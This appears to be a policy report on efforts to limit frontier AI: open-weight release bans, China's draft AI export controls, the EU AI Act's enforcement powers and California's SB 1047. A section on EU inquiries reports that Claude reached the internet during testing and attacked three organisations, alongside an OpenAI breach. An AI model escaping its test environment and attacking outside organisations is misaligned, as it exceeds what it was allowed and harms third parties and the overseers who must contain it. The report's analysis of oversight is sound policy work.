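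At the time of the report, Meta was the main American developer of open models, and the models were much weaker. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, the same month that the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model good enough to alarm its American competitors. The models' abilities have changed even more. Beijing has worried about how well frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Comparing such a model with a search engine no longer makes much sense.

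The marginal risk argument for open release now relies on Chinese models. If people can already download one that is just as capable, an American company adds little danger by publishing its own. This is a good argument for releasing a model that only matches the best open model, but not for releasing one that surpasses it. If each developer goes slightly further than the last, they could eventually release a very dangerous model, even though each step seemed to add little risk.

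Another argument is that if only a few companies hold the best models, they have the power to decide who uses them, at what price and for what. An open letter quoted in New America's *Responsible Use* calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Nolan reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly argued in an August 2026 essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

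Open weights protect users from being cut off or overcharged, but they do much less to spread control over future models, because people who download a model don't get the chips, data and staff needed to train its successor. They still depend on the developer's next decision, which can change quickly, as it did at Meta. In April 2026 Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed but said it hoped to open later versions, according to Fortune (2026). In August it announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Its recent models had by then fallen short of its rivals', as Nolan notes. PauseAI also worries about concentrated power, but it proposes democratic control over whether anyone builds such systems at all.

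Independent research is probably the strongest reason for caution about limits. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and publish embarrassing results without the developer's permission. Much of this work is safety research, which pause groups say the world needs more of. A government could preserve some of this research by requiring developers to give outside researchers supervised access on secure computers. But a developer with a say in choosing those researchers could keep out its critics. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would hinder research less, since researchers can learn a great deal from weaker ones.

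### China's draft export controls

By August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models came from China, according to BOFIT (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. These Chinese models are some months behind the best closed American models. Their developers give the weights away to win users, and hope to earn money from cloud services and support. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the rise of these models to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT hit Chinese developers within two months of each other.

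The Chinese government has been ambivalent about open-weight models. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (July 2026) reported that analysts thought a policy change might be close, as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. Officials had been holding private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Also in July, President Xi Jinping called for more open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into this, because Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable.

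On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said one aim was to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

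The draft puts few limits on open release. Developers who open-source AI technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied, 谢 and 黄 report for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download that week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

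The controls have not yet stopped open release, but they would require a licence for it. Officials who now approve applications automatically could later begin to examine them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow if it chose. The draft would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A strong general model can do both, so officials could have grounds to refuse a licence if they apply those entries to general models and not only to specialised tools. The government invited public comment until 15 November, and exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until final rules take effect.

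### What one country's limit could still do

An American ban on releasing weights would not remove Chinese models from the internet, so it could only delay when a new ability becomes available to everyone. Suppose a closed American model acquires a dangerous ability in January, and a Chinese developer publishes a model with the same ability in August. If an American company would otherwise have published one in June, the ban delays public access by two months, but if the company would have waited until September, the ban causes no delay. The longest possible delay in this example is seven months, which would require the ban to stop a release in January.

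A few months can help if defenders use them, for instance to repair the software that the new models can break into. But the benefit shrinks as Chinese developers catch up, while the harm to American researchers and small companies stays the same. The United States could also try to keep Chinese models out. In July 2026, the research firm Trivium China described Washington as moving to limit their entry into the United States and Beijing as moving to limit their spread abroad. Zuckerberg opposes such restrictions and wants Washington to help American open models compete. A ban on foreign models would restrict law-abiding companies and the cloud services that host models for them, but it would do little to stop criminals who can download the models.

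China is now in a better position than the United States to limit what the public can download, since most of the best open models come from companies under its control. A joint limit would achieve far more than either country could alone. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, where they could discuss such a limit. An American limit might be most valuable in those talks, as something to offer in return for a Chinese one. Security against theft, however, works without anyone else's agreement. A country that protects its companies' unreleased weights keeps its most dangerous models from spreading, whatever other countries publish.

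### Release limits and a halt

Limits on releasing model weights slow the spread of AI capability but don't stop its growth, as a halt would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, so a ban on publishing weights would leave them free to train the next ones. It might help them by removing cheap competitors and leaving more revenue for larger training runs. One reader of Elmore's announcement argued that the protest, by condemning Meta for giving its models away, would make the companies building more advanced models look responsible by comparison.

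A halt would be harder to enforce if many capable open models were already available. Inspectors can find a huge training run by looking for huge data centres, but they would struggle to find thousands of small groups improving a model they had already downloaded, and no treaty could reverse the downloads. Every strong release before a halt therefore makes the halt less effective. For a pause group, this is the best reason to want release limits early, even if the limits do nothing to slow the leading companies.

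However, the issue was hard to campaign on. Programmers generally think well of open source, and in 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047 charged that it would phase out open models. Before the Meta protest, Elmore wrote in an online discussion that the danger of releasing weights took a lot of explaining, even to knowledgeable people, and that people with quite different worries about AI could unite behind a pause. She planned to devote her next several events to calling for a pause.

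## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2023–2026

PauseAI held its first protest in Brussels on 23 May 2023. Volunteers gathered outside a Microsoft office because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on AI risks and to pause AI development until they were prepared. *Rag tag group* (2023), a blog's copy of a Politico report, describes the campaigners as "small but devoted" and notes that Google's chief executive was in Brussels the same week to meet legislators.

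The announcement did not mention the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had drafted the Act in 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of large general models, then usually called foundation models. Negotiators nearly dropped those duties in the last weeks of talks, but the duties became the EU's main rules for frontier AI.

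### The dispute of November 2023

Parliament had to agree on the text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On 9 November, officials in one of the Council's technical committees spoke against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

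France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They wanted a code of conduct instead of binding rules, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. Governments would introduce penalties only after developers had systematically broken the code and officials had analysed the failures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

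The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned against the three governments' paper under the slogan *Save the EU AI Act*, and blamed two years of lobbying by American technology companies, along with French and German AI firms. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, FLI argued that a small company building a product on someone else's model can't change the data or design choices that make the model unsafe, so duties placed on that company come too late. It also argued that developers can ignore a voluntary code or leave it, as X had left the EU's code on disinformation. The three governments had suggested model cards, short documents in which developers describe their models, but FLI objected that nobody outside the company checks them.

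FLI said the proposal would exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". That was an overstatement, since penalties could have been added to the code later, but developers would have had little to fear in the meantime. FLI also signed Avaaz's joint letter *Human rights in the AI Act*, which urged negotiators not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient. ControlAI ran its own campaign and published polling with YouGov showing wide public support for regulation.

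PauseAI seems to have taken no part in the dispute over the Act. It lists an international protest on 21 October 2023 and another on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where Britain was hosting an AI safety summit, but nothing on that dispute. Individual volunteers may have written to their representatives.

Parliament rejected self-regulation and would allow codes of practice only as an addition to binding duties, Digital Watch reported at the time. On 8 December, negotiators reached a deal that kept rules for general-purpose models despite lobbying by some AI start-ups, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Progress on the EU AI Act*. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. Parliament, many other governments and a federation representing 45,000 small businesses also opposed the exemption,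 and nobody can say how much ControlAI's campaign added.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested 10^23 training operations as a rough minimum for models that generate text, images or video. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the rules apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, whether it is paid or free and wherever the developer is based. They therefore cover American companies that offer models in the EU, but not companies that keep their models out of the EU market.

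The definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exception received little attention until 2026.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes from the most advanced abilities and could do serious damage across the EU, for instance to public health or security. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve, although Parliament or the Council can object. Under the American testing bill that PauseAI US endorsed,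 only Congress could change the threshold.

PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have banned training above the same threshold. In the EU, a developer that crosses it must notify the Commission and take on more duties, but can continue training.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses developers of open-weight models from the first two duties if they release them under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk.

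A developer whose model has systemic risk must do four more things under Article 55, which Springlex reproduces:

1. Evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use.
3. Keep records of serious incidents and report them promptly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
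4. Protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack, including theft of the weights.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance which risks it would find unacceptable, tests its models against those limits and reports the results to the AI Office. It also promises to keep developing or selling a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. On paper, this commits the company to halt under certain conditions, but the company largely sets those conditions and is the first to judge whether they apply.

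Signing is voluntary, but the duties are not. A developer may rely on the code to show that it complies until the EU publishes a formal standard, according to the text of Article 55 on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign at all, as reported by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must explain their methods in greater detail, writes Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

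This arrangement addresses most of FLI's 2023 objections to voluntary codes, because Meta still has to obey the law. FLI's objection to self-assessment applies more strongly, since each signatory sets its own limits.

The EU also postponed part of the Act through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). High-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delays concern uses such as hiring and do not change the timetable for general-purpose models. PauseAI's list of posts from spring 2026, when the EU was negotiating the delays, includes nothing about them or the Code. That silence is understandable for the delays, which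 did not affect the rules for frontier models, but less so for the Code, which deals directly with loss of control.

### The powers in force since August 2026

Developers have had to follow the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines.

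If the AI Office suspects that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that its developer has not tested for this properly, it would usually start with a discussion with the developer. It can then demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the documents don't settle the question, it can use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also investigate a systemic risk directly, in particular after a formal alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

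Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses them. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

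The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, Christoph calculates. For most other companies, the fine may cost less than obeying. For example, if a developer had a turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from selling its main model in Europe, withdrawing that model for a year would cost it €4 billion in sales, while the largest fine would be €600 million. The size of the fine alone would not force a withdrawal, though the Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing, and few large companies would want an open conflict with the EU.

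In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough. Its resources are small. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more.

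The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and civil-society organisations, including the non-profit SaferAI, wrote to the Commission before August urging it to use its new powers firmly. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

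### How close this comes to a power to halt

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is stronger than anything in the American states' transparency laws. The Commission could use it to take a leading model off a very large market. If it said it would do the same to any successor without better safeguards, developers in any country would have a strong commercial reason to delay.

The rules do not require developers to get a licence. A developer can train a model of any size without the Commission's approval and sell it before the AI Office has finished reviewing it. FLI and PauseAI had both wanted approval to come first. The AI Office has to notice a problem, gather evidence and justify its demand, so any delay benefits the developer, whereas a delay under a licensing law would hold the model back.

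The market powers also apply only within the EU. A company that withdraws a model in Europe can still sell it in the United States, use it for its own research and train the next one. If the company has already published the weights, a recall will not remove copies that others have downloaded. The Act is an intermediate measure because it does not forbid more powerful models. It could still be used to enforce a halt if the EU decided on one, because the AI Office is learning to inspect the models that a halt would cover.

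### The pause groups return to Brussels

PauseAI brought volunteers from across Europe to Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026 for training, a conference inside the European Parliament and a demonstration outside it. In its call to the demonstration, PauseAI (2026) wrote that the EU had shown leadership with the AI Act and "must go further". It asked the EU to open negotiations on a treaty that would pause frontier development until there was demonstrable progress on safety. It also wanted democratic control over AI and international oversight, including monitoring of computing power, compulsory safety evaluations and enforceable limits on the most dangerous abilities.

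The demand for compulsory evaluations is the closest to the Act, which already requires developers to run their own evaluations. PauseAI did not ask for stricter evaluations under the existing law, and its list did not cover how the Commission should use its new powers in August.

At the conference, Fournes called the Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. He pointed to another source of European influence, the Dutch company ASML, whose machines, built with optics from the German company Zeiss, are needed to produce the most advanced chips. Two months earlier, PauseAI had protested in Amsterdam to demand that ASML stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence. Controls on those machines could slow training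 everywhere, whereas the Act can only affect what companies sell in Europe.

Several members of Parliament shared PauseAI's concern. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, called loss of control a real threat. Ondřej Kolář warned that something terrible could happen unless legislators regulated the pace of development. None of them is reported to have promised a bill or a vote. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, also spoke, mainly about jobs. About 100 people then demonstrated outside.

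Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, went furthest, saying that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development." But she also proposed working with the companies' chief executives on a framework, which could mean something much weaker. PauseAI's leaders later wrote that Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support, which they took as confirmation that politicians need organised voters behind them. They had a reason to stress this, since they were raising money to organise those voters, but her request was plausible for a politician in a parliament with no majority for a halt.

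In August 2026 WeMove Europe, which campaigns mainly through online petitions, asked for a temporary pause and legal responsibility for AI companies in the same petition. PauseAI's February demands did not include liability, although the group's general proposal does. Combining the two makes sense in Europe because the Act's fines punish developers without compensating the people they have harmed. But people who are unsure about a pause can still sign because they want companies to pay for damage, so the number of signatures would not show how many people support a pause.

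### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of the Commission's new powers came days before they took effect, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office began to look into both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry public on 14 October. The Commission had sent each company a request for information, seeking more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

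*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers soon disputed whether the Act applied. Both incidents happened during tests. The Act exempts research in its definition of a general-purpose model, and a separate provision excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

The opposing argument is based on Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". That word would mean little if nothing a company did before release could break the rules. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could therefore count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

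Whether the exemption for work before release applies may depend on which models were involved. A company that was already selling a model when it ran the test would struggle to claim the exemption. A company testing an experimental model that nobody outside had used would have a much stronger case. If the exemption is read narrowly, the Commission could supervise experiments inside American laboratories, which the Trump administration would surely resist. But a broad reading would prevent the Commission from acting on a dangerous model until its developer put it on sale. Pause groups fear that developers could lose control of a model before then, and in these two cases the models did their damage during testing.

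On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. In the newest report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic".

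A formal investigation could end in a fine, or in binding promises about how the companies isolate models during tests. Such promises could have a wider effect than a fine, because they might govern work done long before a model goes on sale. They would still allow that work to continue, unlike the injunction Florida wants against OpenAI.

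## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In August 2024, PauseAI US asked people in California to lobby for SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had introduced it that February. It would have been the first American law to make AI developers guard against catastrophes, according to Obsolete's *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*. Three organisations, none of them a pause group, sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to develop and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

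### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if that computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of such a model made by further training, called fine-tuning, that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the largest training run so far. A state agency could change the computation thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

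The duties all concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime for a person. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal-risk test that defenders of open models favour.

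The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against sophisticated hackers, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and follow a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, how it would allow for later changes to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would publish a redacted version and show the state attorney general the full text on request. A shutdown meant stopping both training and the finished model, but only for copies the developer controlled. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to check who their customers were and be able to cut off a training run.

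After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law. The restriction on internal use addressed the fear of losing control of a model in the laboratory. The federal testing bill that PauseAI US later endorsed would not restrict internal use.

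The developer's general duty would have been to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. This last factor would have put pressure on the least careful company, but also given every company a partial defence if the whole industry was careless.

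From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. They could not silence or punish employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who warned the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

The attorney general could have sued for damages and court orders. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused injury or loss or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $200 million in computation, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill would not have banned the development of more powerful models when it took effect. Its closest equivalent to a power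 to halt development was a court order, which the state would have had to win case by case.

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener accepted many amendments when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August. Calvin explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the version the privacy committee analysed in June with the bill as passed.

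| | June 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |
| False statements of compliance | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
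| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Neither named |
| Outside audit | Certificate required before release from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate |

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" did more than any other change to move the bill away from a halt. Developers would answer only for their own conduct and would no longer have to vouch for the result, which they might be unable to do for a model more capable than any yet built. The certificate in the June version had also served as a permission requirement, much like the one FLI proposed in 2023.

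Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom, but that he would not accept amendments "that would make it weak". Anthropic had written to him in July that it could not support the bill without changes. Fortune (2024) reported that the company became more favourable after he adopted several of its suggestions.

### PauseAI US's appeal

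Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of PauseAI US published *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* shortly before the Appropriations hearing. They asked readers to email the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, and to phone both offices, preferably on 13 or 14 August. In the emails, readers were to ask the two legislators to advance the bill "without watering it down". Elmore and De Simone said the emails and calls would take less than five minutes.

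The appeal argued that the bill would set a benchmark for AI safety, reduce existential risk and promote safety research. It added that leading AI scientists supported the bill, that other states might follow California, and that without it companies would continue a "race to the bottom". It did not explain how the bill would have these effects. The bill could have weakened companies' incentive to cut corners on safety, because it would have bound careful and careless companies alike. It would have done much less to slow the race to build more powerful models, PauseAI US's main concern, because a company that took reasonable care could still have trained models as fast as it liked.

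The appeal did not mention a pause. Elmore and De Simone did not explain why, but there was an obvious practical reason. As one reader of the appeal noted, legislators' offices mostly count callers for and against a bill. A one-minute call therefore leaves no room for a second, larger demand. Callers who asked for a pause would also have helped opponents portray the bill as a ban.

In an early version of the appeal, the organisers said the bill was "stalled" in committee because of lobbying and misinformation. A reader pointed out that the committee routinely holds any bill that would cost the state more than $150,000 so that it can consider them all together. The organisers admitted the mistake and changed the wording. Several readers said they had called or written, but there is no way to tell whether this affected the committee. The committee advanced the bill, as PauseAI US had asked,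 but weakened it despite the group's request not to.

FLI's representative, Landon Klein, spoke in support of the bill at a June hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The privacy committee's list of about forty registered supporters that month includes neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US.

### A bill sold as far from a pause

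The bill's defenders distinguished it from a halt. A week before the Appropriations hearing, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor and legislative leaders. They called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They stressed that the bill had no licensing regime, did not require companies to get permission to train or deploy a model, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not even impose strict liability for a catastrophe.

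Wiener told the June hearing that developers would not need a licence or the state's approval to build or release a model, according to CalMatters. The privacy committee likewise wrote in its analysis that the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban AI above a computation threshold. The claim about licensing was slightly overstated for the June version, which required a certificate before release, but it was accurate for the final bill.

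Some of these defenders had also called for a pause. Russell signed FLI's March 2023 open letter, as did Elon Musk, who cautiously supported SB 1047. The committee's analysis quoted the letter at length as evidence that the risks were serious. People who wanted a halt and people who wanted only safety tests could agree on the danger and the bill while disagreeing about what should come next.

PauseAI US could accept the "bare minimum" argument without contradicting itself, since a minimum leaves room to ask for more. Senator Scott Wiener's other main argument was harder to reconcile with the group's views. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, he called the bill a "light touch" measure that turned the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. If the companies were already doing most of what the bill required, and PauseAI US thought they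 were still heading for disaster, the law would mainly have stopped them from getting worse.

### Open models, unclear duties and size

Opponents' most serious charge was that the bill would gradually eliminate open models. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The letter argued that developers who publish a model can't control what others do with it, and so can't accept liability for it. According to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that few people would build on a model if its developer had to be able to shut it down.

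The final bill largely addressed Li's objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so downloaded copies would not have contained an off switch. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties as a developer. Calvin pointed out that the original developer would be responsible for a criminal's use of a modified model only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

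The objection about liability was stronger. A developer that published a covered model would have had to account for users who removed its safeguards, and the privacy committee itself doubted that this was possible. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computation needed to reach the main threshold. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee put that at about 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, which is about one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion reportedly used to train GPT-4.

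The bill would therefore have phased out open models only if models became dangerous enough. Developers could have kept publishing models too weak to enable a critical harm. Once models were strong enough to do so, the prohibition on release would have applied to open ones first, because users can remove their safeguards. Opponents saw this as the bill's main fault, but it was a good reason for a group that had protested against Meta's releases to support the bill.

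Opponents also complained that the duties were unclear. The California Chamber of Commerce called them "vague and impractical" and objected that developers would have to foresee misuse by strangers. The chamber had a good case against one exemption, which the committee removed in June. It let a developer escape the bill's other duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but the developer had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The chamber said the rule "illogically prevents" developers "from training frontier models altogether". This was an overstatement, because a developer that could not certify its model could still have trained it under the bill's ordinary duties.

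In reply to the broader complaint, Calvin said that courts have long applied the standard of reasonable care. But they have applied it to activities like driving and surgery, where there is plenty of experience of what careful people do, so the first few developers to be sued would have had little idea what a court would expect. A more precise bill would have had to specify tests and safeguards, which could soon have become outdated, and Anthropic had objected to rigid rules.

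The third main objection was that size is a poor measure of risk. The coalition noted that the cost of computation falls quickly, so one company might be regulated for training a model for just over $100 million, while a competitor that trained a similar model for less six months later would not be. The privacy committee accepted that the right computation threshold might be higher or lower than 10^26, so it let an agency revise the number. That did not address falling costs, because the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum. The EU's rules have no minimum cost. SB 1047's cost threshold was as much a political choice as a technical one, since it let Wiener promise start-ups that the bill would not affect them.

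Many start-ups remained worried. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather forecasting company acknowledged that the bill would not cover its model, but feared that large developers would pass the costs on to the small companies that build on their models. A study by Encina Advisors, as described on Publicnow, concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. Bengio and colleagues replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

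### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate approved it the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Other published counts differ slightly.

Both sides then turned to Newsom, who had until the end of September to decide on the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. About 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, publicly supported it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in favour of the bill.

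On 29 September Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions".
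- Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

Newsom also rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might be right to act without Congress. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill's main effect would have been to make developers write, publish and follow such protocols.

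Newsom's worry about smaller models was an argument for a broader bill, while his worry about basic functions was an argument for a narrower one. The second worry was also weak, because SB 1047 put its duties on the developer of a very large model, and a business that used the model to summarise emails would have had none. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and had raised neither objection while there was time to amend it.

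The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 29 votes, which was enough, but its 49 votes in the Assembly were five short.

### Whether moderation paid

Supporters of a halt could conclude from SB 1047 that moderation gained very little, and that if companies will fight a modest rule as hard as a ban, a group might as well ask for the ban. Wiener gave up the new regulator, the criminal penalties and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm, yet the large developers still opposed the bill and its critics still predicted that the industry would leave. OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it. After the veto, Aguirre wrote in FLI's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the "furious lobbying"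 could only mean that the companies wanted to be "accountable to no one".

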